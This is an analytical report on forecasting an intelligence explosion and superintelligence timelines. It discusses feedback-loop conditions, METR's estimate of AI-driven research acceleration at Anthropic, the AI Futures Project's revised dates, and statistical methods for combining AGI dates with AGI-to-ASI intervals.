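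Research taste is difficult to measure. The project can compare AI with the range of ability among human researchers, but beyond the best human it has to assume that taste keeps improving in a similar way. The model tracks skill at AI research, so the project also has to assume how far beyond SAR AI must get before it leads in other fields. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that the model had badly underestimated how much AI was already speeding up progress, but they reached no firm conclusion about which part was wrong.

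### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that AGI would lead quickly to superintelligence in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). The first is that a claim this bold needs strong evidence, and he thinks Chalmers and Bostrom provide too little. The others are that good ideas get harder to find, that some part of the process will become a bottleneck, that physical limits will stop the growth, and that large gains in computing often bring only small gains in ability.

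Thorstad's point that ideas are getting harder to find is supported by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who studied Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. They found that sustaining this pace took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. But the same figures can also support the other side. Effort doubled about four times in that period while chip density doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of density. That is an $r$ of about 5, and an explosion needs only an $r$ above 1, so ideas can get much harder to find without ruling one out. Chan and colleagues note that Bloom's team counted spending on equipment as well as labour, so $r$ for labour alone would be lower.

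The objection about limits is right in the long run, since no process can improve forever, but how much it matters depends on where the limits are. An explosion that stopped after making software a thousand times as efficient might still produce ASI. Chan and colleagues accept that $r$ must eventually fall below 1 and say that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

Thorstad's last objection fits the evidence well, because exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains on tests. But many tests use scales on which equal steps represent equal ratios. For example, a chess program that gains 400 Elo points has ten times the odds of winning against the same opponent, so a linear gain on that scale isn't small. The feedback loop depends on how much more research an AI can do after each gain, which Cunningham and colleagues have tried to calculate.

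His demand for evidence is the hardest to answer, because Chalmers and Bostrom offered almost no measurements. The estimates of $r$ partly meet it, but two of the three ranges include values both above and below 1.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues, most of them academic economists, object to Good's word "unquestionably". AI could do all AI research and still not cause an explosion if ideas got harder to find quickly enough. They test instead for "self-sustaining acceleration", which means that AI progress speeds up with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Their condition, in simplified form, is

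$$r\times\varepsilon\times6.5>1$$

The return to research is again $r$, but research effort here includes computing power. The symbol $\varepsilon$ is the proportional rise in research effort when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The 6.5 is the number of ECI points AI gains when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient.

They set $r$ at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. The condition is then met if one more ECI point makes research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by at least 15%.

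Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain from the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies hadn't shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers later reported that a preview of its Mythos model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. At 15% per point, productivity would have risen about ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough.

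That conclusion depends heavily on $r$. Cunningham and colleagues list three estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and each gives a different threshold if research effort still triples every year:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times (first stage of training only) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages) | 2.1 | 7% |

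With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% would be enough. But research effort is probably growing faster than before. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort lowers $r$ and raises the threshold again. These numbers suggest that the gain has not yet reached the threshold, but the margin is too small to rely on.

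The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and recent models may add more per point than earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to rise and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues cite this analysis and add that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. Lifland and colleagues argue from later data that the gain per point must have been increasing.

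Another reply is that AI progress also feeds on itself through the economy. Better AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data, which produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues include these economic loops in a fuller version of the condition, under which progress could accelerate even if the software loop were too weak on its own. But this acceleration would be slower, because it depends on building data centres. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

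Even if the condition is met, the acceleration could be temporary. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Training as a whole becomes only 1.98 times as efficient, because the other process now uses almost all the computing power. Some improvements also have low limits. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, research can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which AI quickly completes the parts of research it is good at, and progress is then limited by the remaining parts.

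Even tasks that AI can't do at all might not stop the loop. In 2026, Davidson, working with Basil Halperin and two other economists, found that explosive growth is possible in principle despite such tasks, as long as AI takes over research on software and hardware fast enough. Nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate.

### What Hinton, Bengio and others claim

The paper by Chan and colleagues attracted attention in September 2026 mainly because of its authors, who include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

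They make four main claims about AI research:

- AI is on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it.
- Preliminary evidence suggests that this could cause an intelligence explosion, which they define as years of progress compressed into months or less.
- The gains in productivity have not yet reached the level needed.
- Diminishing returns probably wouldn't prevent an explosion, while the evidence on computing power is mixed.

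They give no date for ASI and no probability of an explosion. The 17-month figure for a tenfold speedup applies only after full automation, and only if $r$ stays at the estimated level and no other bottleneck appears.

The paper says that an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. It also describes three dangers: society might not adapt in time, people might lose control of AI, and a company or government with a small lead might gain overwhelming power. It recommends that governments collect data from inside AI companies, prepare ways to slow automated research and plan for the effects. It argues that the stakes are high enough to justify acting now even if an explosion isn't likely.

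The list of signatories is good evidence that senior researchers take the possibility seriously, but it adds little support for the paper's numerical estimates. The estimates of $r$ come from Ho and Whitfill. Davidson, whose work at Forethought shaped this kind of model, is also an author. Pachocki and Clark know more than outsiders about how AI companies use AI, but the paper relies on published sources.

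### From better software to every field

An AI company whose software improves ten times as fast doesn't necessarily have an ASI. In the models, $S$ usually measures efficiency, and greater efficiency means more AI researchers of the same quality. Ord therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion". He regards it as a lower bound, because the AIs could also work on making themselves more intelligent, but he says nobody has properly modelled that.

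Chan and colleagues also consider AI that becomes more capable instead of cheaper. To keep the same equation, they assume that the effective number of researchers rises in line with capability, which they admit is questionable. This assumption could be too cautious, since a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. It could also be too generous if a more capable AI still has to wait for the same experiments.

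ASI must also be far ahead in nearly all fields, but the feedback loop requires AI to be good at only one. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Broad abilities accelerate only if the strength of the feedback, plus a term for how the effect of efficiency gains on those abilities changes, exceeds 1. For example, a feedback strength of 1.1 is enough for software to keep accelerating. But if each doubling of efficiency has 13% less effect on broad abilities than the one before, the sum falls to 0.9, and progress in those abilities slows even as algorithms improve at an accelerating rate.

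AGI could lead quickly to superintelligence because an AI that improves training code can run the code and see within hours whether it is better. Chan and colleagues expect advances in biology to depend more on slower and noisier evidence from the real world. Cells take time to grow, and a trial that measures five-year survival has to follow patients for five years.

An AI could be a better biologist than any person without making biology move quickly, because it would still have to wait for experimental results, as human scientists do. It might choose better experiments or notice things in published data that others had missed. If biological judgment comes mostly from seeing many experiments succeed or fail, AI can't learn it much faster than laboratories produce results. If general reasoning and existing data are enough, AI could learn much of it without waiting for new experiments.

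Cunningham and colleagues describe one way that narrow progress could spread to other fields. An AI working only to improve benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use. An AI using it could learn a new field from as little evidence as a human expert gets. The models can't predict when AI will make that discovery, or whether making software more efficient brings it closer.

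## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is probably already speeding up research at the leading AI companies, but nobody knows by how much. The best evidence comes from a study of Anthropic that METR published on November 5, 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was the main reason. Five days later the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier, largely because of that estimate.

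### METR's study of Anthropic

METR staff worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 to produce METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on benchmarks, training methods, computing power, staffing and spending on AI agents, but they didn't try the unreleased models. The effort was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

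The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an explanatory page, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so the models don't all have to take the same tests. To look for acceleration, an analyst fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then compares the slopes:

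$$\text{acceleration}=\frac{\text{points gained per year after the date}}{\text{points gained per year before it}}$$

METR estimated that Anthropic's progress was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends partly on models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them, code-named Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October. METR dated each model from when most employees could use it. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher than the acceleration of 1.7 given in the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer, unreleased models. Including these models also makes it harder to argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos arrived, and then continued at its old pace. Someone looking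 only at public models could argue that, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR's overall conclusion also draws on interviews and on evidence it couldn't publish. Most of the team thought that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

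METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It subjectively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one researcher told METR hiring was probably the biggest factor, and that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI contributed.

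Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. METR found that AI couldn't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although staff described "signs of life". The study is therefore evidence that people using AI are building better AI faster, but not that AI can do the work without them, as SAR (the superhuman AI researcher) requires.

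### How far to trust the estimate

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes in full. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, but accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check.

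Outsiders therefore have to judge the estimate mainly by the index, which is not very precise. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other choices in the analysis, such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty, the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

Including models from every developer gives an acceleration of only 1.4. METR suggests that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to its normal pace look like acceleration. For example, if the earlier pace in the data was three-quarters of Anthropic's normal pace, an acceleration of 1.9 would be about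 1.4 relative to its normal pace.

The index also mostly covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI can improve a lot at those without being close to replacing researchers. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt expects that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time at easily checked software tasks that would take a person years or decades. Yet he puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%.

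Ramez Naam's figures from inside OpenAI support the same conclusion, since AI's time horizon on research tasks there grew slowly in months when Anthropic was supposedly improving its models twice as fast. Both findings could be right, because they concern different companies and OpenAI researchers' requests are messier than benchmark questions. But if research is more like Naam's tasks than like METR's benchmarks, the doubling is weaker evidence about how soon AI could take over.

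METR's estimate may also be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and AECI scores have at times grown more slowly than real-world effects. Model 2 may be an example. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz notes that it scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5, about a month of progress, although Anthropic found it noticeably better for internal work. He suspects Anthropic left out some general skills because the model was only for internal use.

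METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR says it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. Rapid progress might attract investors but could also attract regulators, so it isn't obvious which answer would have suited the company.

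Anthropic's public estimate had been lower. Its August risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

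The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against the policy.

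### Why a twelvefold gain can mean only a doubling

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The company's progress only doubled, which may seem odd if the employees were right.

One explanation is that AI speeds up only part of the work. If AI makes a share $f$ of a project 12 times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole project speeds up by

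$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/12}$$

If AI makes tasks that take up 90% of a project's time go 12 times as fast, the whole project goes less than six times as fast. If those tasks take up only 55% of the time, the project goes about twice as fast. The other 45% could be time spent waiting for a training run to finish, which no assistant can shorten much without more chips. An employee who reports a 12-fold speedup may therefore be right about their own tasks, even if the whole project speeds up much less.

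People also take on different work when some tasks start to take less effort. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try many more ideas. If they were already running the most promising experiments, the additional ones are probably less valuable on average. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in a survey published in May. It warned that measures of speed can be too high when people do extra tasks that are easy for AI but wouldn't otherwise have been worth doing.

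The polls are also weak evidence. Employees answered with emoji, and the programmers in METR's earlier trial had misjudged how much AI helped them. In its 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample and the way its questions were framed. Greenblatt had similar doubts when staff reported a fourfold productivity gain with the Mythos preview. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he asked what the question had been and how long people had spent on it. He would have moved his timelines much earlier if he had believed the answer.

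A randomised trial would be better, but such trials are getting harder to run. When METR (2026) repeated its study of programmers, some avoided taking part or left out tasks because they didn't want to work without AI. AI would probably have helped most with the missing tasks, so METR thinks the result understates the benefit. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put some people off.

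Still, because chips are scarce and ideas get harder to find, doubling progress would require much more than doubling productivity. If, for example, progress rises with the square root of researchers' output when the supply of chips stays on its old path, doubling progress would take a fourfold gain in output. So if METR's estimate is right, the true gain in productivity is probably a factor well above 2, even if it is also well below 12.

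### What the companies say about automation

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were each adding eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since a longer program isn't necessarily a better one.

In September 2026 Anthropic released an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. According to the index, Claude "led" under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August, with people still supervising. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

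The share rose from 1% to 26% in six months. If it keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it will be about 51% in February 2027 and reach 100% in early 2028. If the odds (the share divided by the remainder) keep multiplying by the same factor instead, as they often do when something new spreads, the share will be about 92% in February 2027. Two data points aren't enough to tell which projection is right, and neither accounts for the possibility that the last tasks will be the hardest.

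OpenAI made a similar claim in September 2026, when it said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities and direct the work. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI describes the intern as an assistant, much as METR does in its account of Anthropic, and the 2028 target is the company's own goal, so neither is independent evidence of how quickly AI will take over the rest of the research.

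Combined revenue figures can give a misleading impression of acceleration. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue at the leading companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Even if neither company's growth rate had changed, the total would have sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

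### How the AI Futures Project's dates changed

The AI Futures Project first moved its dates later, then earlier. The table mostly gives Daniel Kokotajlo's dates, which have tended to be the earliest in the group. The rows aren't directly comparable because their milestones differ. For example, the automated coder comes before SAR.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo's median was 2027 |
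| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and other authors' were in the later 2020s or early 2030s |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 |
| August 2026 | SAR | Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 10, 2026 | SAR | All the authors thought it likely in 2027 |
| November 10, 2026 | TED-AI | The authors gave a 35–65% chance before 2028 |

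The first two rows come from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, whose author worked on the scenario and suggests treating it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome. In spring 2026, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder to before late 2029. In August, it said its dates were only slightly earlier than before and that it was somewhat more confident in them because its model and evidence had improved.

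METR's study came out less than three months later. Lifland and colleagues take it to mean that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Splitting a doubling so that AI is responsible for 80% of it gives about the same number:

$$2^{0.8}\approx1.74$$

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the project's model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. The authors estimated that AI's contribution was now five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Yet according to Second Thoughts, when the project graded its 2025 predictions, it found that the speedup from AI had been only 17% of what it had predicted. Either AI's contribution rose sharply within a year or the two estimates measure different things.

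Lifland and colleagues checked the new date with several methods:

| Method | When it puts SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste (its judgment about which experiments to run) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' self-reported productivity gains exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation index | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each extra ECI point adds to research productivity | July or December 2027 |
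| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson that assumes an intelligence explosion driven by software | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the AI Futures Model in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of the trend extrapolations leave out any further speedup from automation, so their dates could be too late. The result of the method that uses productivity per ECI point depends on when the speedup began. It gives December 2027 if employees' reports are accurate, and July 2027 if AI wasn't contributing meaningfully a year ago.

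The dates agree fairly well, but the methods aren't independent. Most rely on figures from Anthropic, and several use the self-reports that METR considers weak or the estimate of 1.7. If Anthropic is unusual, or the 1.7 is too high, several dates would be wrong in the same direction. Davidson's model assumes an intelligence explosion, so it doesn't test whether one will happen.

Another problem with the February 2027 date is that the project got it by discarding nearly every run of a model that had just failed, then trusting the few that were left. Those runs match the new estimate, but possibly for the wrong reasons. Runs that also match a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026 give a later date for SAR, because they imply that AI's contribution has been growing more slowly.

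### A quick response or a weak model?

A large revision can be the right response to surprising evidence. Suppose a forecaster was 80% sure that the model was roughly right, and thought a figure of 1.7 was ten times as likely if the model was wrong as if it was right. After learning that the true figure was 1.7, the forecaster should lower that 80% to about 29%.

However, 1.7 is only METR's central figure. METR also gave a wide range and a subjective guess about AI's share of the speedup. At the bottom of that range, total progress is 1.3 times as fast and AI's part of the speedup is about 1.2. That wouldn't have surprised Greenblatt, who, according to Mowshowitz, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. If METR's report was only three times as likely in a world where the model was wrong, the same forecaster's confidence in the model would fall from 80% to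 about 57%. A forecaster who takes METR's central figure as a fact will therefore lower their confidence far too much.

The evidence changed Mowshowitz's view only slightly, because the companies had been saying much the same thing for months. He was more surprised that METR's staff hadn't expected substantial acceleration.

The miss counts against the AI Futures Project's model, though the project deserves credit for publishing probabilities that could turn out badly wrong and for admitting the miss within five days. The model's August version was supposed to include the uncertainty about AI's effect on research, yet all the authors' distributions gave the new estimate very little chance. The project hasn't worked out what went wrong, so it can't yet say whether the repaired model would have predicted the past year any better.

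The November dates therefore depend mostly on an interpretation of METR's report, and less on the model. They could change quickly again if Anthropic's own analysis gives a lower figure, or if its next few models fall back to the old trend. The forecast for SAR also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, though the forecasters and Anthropic's chief executive are now calling for one.

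## How is a superintelligence date derived from an AGI date?

Forecasters derive most ASI dates by adding an estimate of the time between AGI and ASI to an AGI date. Adding the median interval to the median AGI date usually gives an ASI date that is too early. The ASI date also depends on whether an early AGI is likely to be followed by a short interval, and on any conditions attached to the original forecasts.

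### Working through an example

Suppose AGI arrives at the start of 2029 (30% likely), 2035 (40%) or 2050 (30%), and superintelligence follows 0.5, 1.5, 6 or 30 years later, each with a 25% chance. If the length of this interval doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, the chance of any combination of AGI date and interval is the chance of that date multiplied by the chance of that interval.

| AGI arrives | Interval 0.5 years | 1.5 years | 6 years | 30 years | Chance of each |
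|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | mid-2029 | mid-2030 | start of 2035 | 2059 | 7.5% |
| 2035 | mid-2035 | mid-2036 | 2041 | 2065 | 10% |
| 2050 | mid-2050 | mid-2051 | 2056 | 2080 | 7.5% |

ASI arrives by the end of 2035 in four of the twelve pairings, which have a combined probability of 32.5%. The cumulative probability passes 50% in 2041, making that the median ASI date. Adding the median interval of 3.75 years (halfway between 1.5 and 6) to the median AGI date of 2035 gives an earlier date, late 2038. The two results differ because a long interval can delay ASI by decades, while a short one can bring it forward by only a few years.

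### If the date and the interval are linked

Now suppose that early AGI tends to be followed by a short interval. The 2029 case is then paired with only the two short intervals, the 2050 case with only the two long ones, and the 2035 case with all four equally. Each interval still has a 25% chance overall, but the ASI forecast changes a lot. It changes in the other direction if early AGI tends to be followed by a long interval.

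| | Early AGI, short interval | No link | Early AGI, long interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI by the end of 2035 | 40% | 32.5% | 25% |
| Chance of ASI reaches 50% | 2036 | 2041 | 2050 |
| ASI after 2060 | 25% | 17.5% | 10% |

So two people could agree completely about AGI and about the interval, and still have medians for ASI that are 14 years apart.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, gives two good reasons to expect the link in the left-hand column. First, AI can improve itself through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories. Software is the fastest of these loops and will probably be automated first, so if automation comes early, software is likely to drive the progress that follows. Second, if each improvement in AI is hard to find, AGI will take longer to arrive, and so will later advances.

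*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* has an example of such a common cause. If training AGI takes 100,000 times less computation than the paper's central estimate, AGI arrives sooner and the transition to it is also much faster. That transition runs from AI that can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. Because it ends where the AGI-to-ASI interval begins, it is only indirect evidence about that interval.

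There are also arguments for the opposite link. *gradual take off implies shorter timelines* argues that, for any given difficulty of building AGI, gradual progress means AGI arrives earlier. This makes sense if early systems bring in money and help with research. But nobody knows how difficult AGI is, so forecasters should treat an early arrival as evidence that AI is easy to improve.

Daniel Kokotajlo raises a different doubt in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). If AGI comes late, companies will by then have built up vast amounts of computing power, which could make the next stage extremely fast. In the project's model, however, early arrival tends to be followed by fast progress. Better research taste alone would make each doubling of AI's contribution to research take at most about 0.7 times as long as the one before in 17% of all runs, and in 35% of runs in which AI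 takes over coding in 2027. The project assumed part of this link by building the model so that coding ability and research taste improve at related rates.

A forecaster can't work out how AGI's arrival date affects the wait for ASI from separate forecasts of each. In December 2025 Eli Lifland gave a 50% chance of an automated coder by mid-2032, and a 60% chance that ASI would follow within three years of one. If the two are independent, there is a 30% chance that both happen, which would bring ASI by mid-2035. That chance rises to 50% if ASI always follows within three years when the coder arrives by mid-2032, and falls to 10% if an early coder makes a quick follow-up as unlikely as these figures allow. The total chance of ASI by mid-2035 would be somewhat higher in each case, since other combinations of coder date and wait also lead to ASI by then. Lifland's project has since moved its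 dates much earlier, but the same problem applies to any such pair of figures.

Simulations avoid this problem because every run produces both dates. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, thought the model was too confident about the automated coder, so he lowered its chance of arriving by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. To match these chances, he gave runs with a coder before 2030 about six-sevenths of their previous weight and runs with a coder after January 2035 about twice their previous weight. Each run kept its own interval between the two dates, so reweighting preserved the link between them and produced a new distribution for TED-AI (AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks).

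He also changed some intervals by hand. He capped many of the long ones because the model leaves out the automation of chip production, and he gave a quarter of the runs a six-month minimum to allow for delays the model might have missed.

Some AGI models can't be used to estimate the interval between AGI and ASI. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats programming and research taste as a single skill, so its author regards it as a forecast of when AI research will be automated, not of what happens next. To get an ASI date from it, a forecaster has to take an interval from another source and guess how that interval relates to the model's automation date.

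### Why the ASI forecast is usually wider

The spread of the ASI date combines the spread of the AGI date $A$ and the interval $I$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A+I)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(I)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,I)$$

The covariance is positive if early AGI tends to be followed by a short interval, and zero if there is no link. In the example, the standard deviation is 8 years for the AGI date. For the ASI date, it is 15 years with no link, 18 if early AGI tends to be followed by a short interval, and still 10 if early AGI tends to be followed by a long one. An ASI forecast can be narrower than the AGI forecast it is derived from only if later AGI tends to be followed by a shorter interval. For example, if AGI comes either in 2030 with an interval of 10 years or in 2050 with an interval of 5 years, ASI comes in either 2040 or 2055. The possible AGI dates are 20 years apart, and the possible ASI dates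 are 15 years apart.

The interval between AGI and superintelligence can easily be more uncertain than the AGI date. On October 26, 2026, Metaculus forecasters' lower and upper quartiles for the arrival of weakly general AI were September 2026 and November 2029, about three years apart. Their quartiles for the interval from weakly general AI to superintelligence were 8 and 117 months, about nine years apart.

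There is also less evidence about how fast progress will be after automation than about when automation will arrive. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he didn't trust his project's model much on the arrival date, and trusted it even less on the speed afterward. He expected little new evidence on that speed within a year, and thought disputes about how to model it mattered more than the exact input values.

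### Does Metaculus contradict itself?

Metaculus forecasts of the interval from AGI to superintelligence have been fairly stable. The median was 42 months in November 2024, 30 months in July 2025, 33 months in October 2025 and 28 months in October 2026. The upper quartile stayed at roughly ten to twelve years, and in July 2025 forecasters gave a 12% probability to an interval of more than 50 years.

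Adding the interval to Metaculus' median date for weak AGI gives a rough date for superintelligence. That date can be compared with the site's median for general AI, the version with the robotics test. Each row of the table uses figures from a single copy of the site. The two earlier rows come from copies of the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020).

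| Date of copy | Weak AGI | Interval | Sum | General AI | Superintelligence comes first by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2027 | 42 months | April 2031 | July 2032 | 15 months |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | 33 months | July 2030 | June 2033 | 35 months |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | 28 months | January 2030 | November 2030 | 10 months |

Every time, superintelligence seems to arrive before general AI, which looks absurd.

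These figures are from the same day, so the gap doesn't come from mixing copies from different dates, though mixing them can change its size. In late July 2026, the medians were August 2028 for weak AGI and October 2032 for general AI. Adding the previous October's figure of 33 months to the weak AGI median gives May 2031, which is 17 months before the general AI median. A reader commenting on an AI Futures Project post gave the site's AGI median as February 2033 on September 4, 2026. If that was the general AI question, the median moved more than two years earlier in under eight weeks.

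The definitions don't resolve the contradiction either. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, which copies the Metaculus criteria, requires every part of the general AI test to be something that at least some humans can do. Metaculus' superintelligence can do anything people could do in 2021 as well as the best of them, so it should pass. However, the general AI question also requires somebody to test the system and announce the result, which could delay the general AI date by a few months.

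But forecasters may be responding to the question titles more than to the detailed criteria. Someone who pictures superintelligence as software in a data centre, and thinks robots are a long way off, could easily give a short interval and a late date for general AI. The wording of the target does affect the forecasts. In October 2025 the median interval was 33 months for superintelligent AI but 22 months for a "superintelligent oracle".

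The questions also drew different groups of forecasters. By October 2026, about 1,800 people had answered the weak AGI question and 1,900 the general AI one, but only 357 had answered the one on the interval. If those 357 expect faster progress than the rest, adding their interval to the AGI date gives an earlier superintelligence date than the larger group would forecast. The public totals don't show whether they do. Some of the forecasts may also be out of date, since the lower quartile for weak AGI in the October 2026 copy was September 23, more than a month before the copy was made. Or some forecasters may think that a system has already met the criteria and nobody has resolved the question.

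The biggest problem is that the check adds two medians. The sum is the right median if the earliest AGI dates always go with the shortest intervals, but it can be years too early if dates and intervals are independent. Fitting smooth curves to the October 2026 quartiles and assuming independence gives a median of about 2032 for superintelligence and a little over a 40% chance that it arrives by November 2030. General AI has a 50% chance of arriving by then, so the two forecasts don't contradict each other. With the October 2025 figures, the same rough method puts the medians for superintelligence and general AI at about the same date.

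The Metaculus figures could therefore be consistent only if the date and the interval aren't too closely linked. Even then, they would leave very little time between general AI and superintelligence. Such a short gap is plausible if the robotics test is what delays general AI, but hard to believe if general AI is meant to be an early step toward superintelligence. In either case, it would be a mistake to quote January 2030 as Metaculus' forecast for superintelligence.

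### How to undo a condition

If a forecast assumes some condition $C$, the overall chance of the event by year $t$ is

$$P(\text{by }t)=P(C)\,P(\text{by }t\mid C)+P(\text{not }C)\,P(\text{by }t\mid\text{not }C)$$

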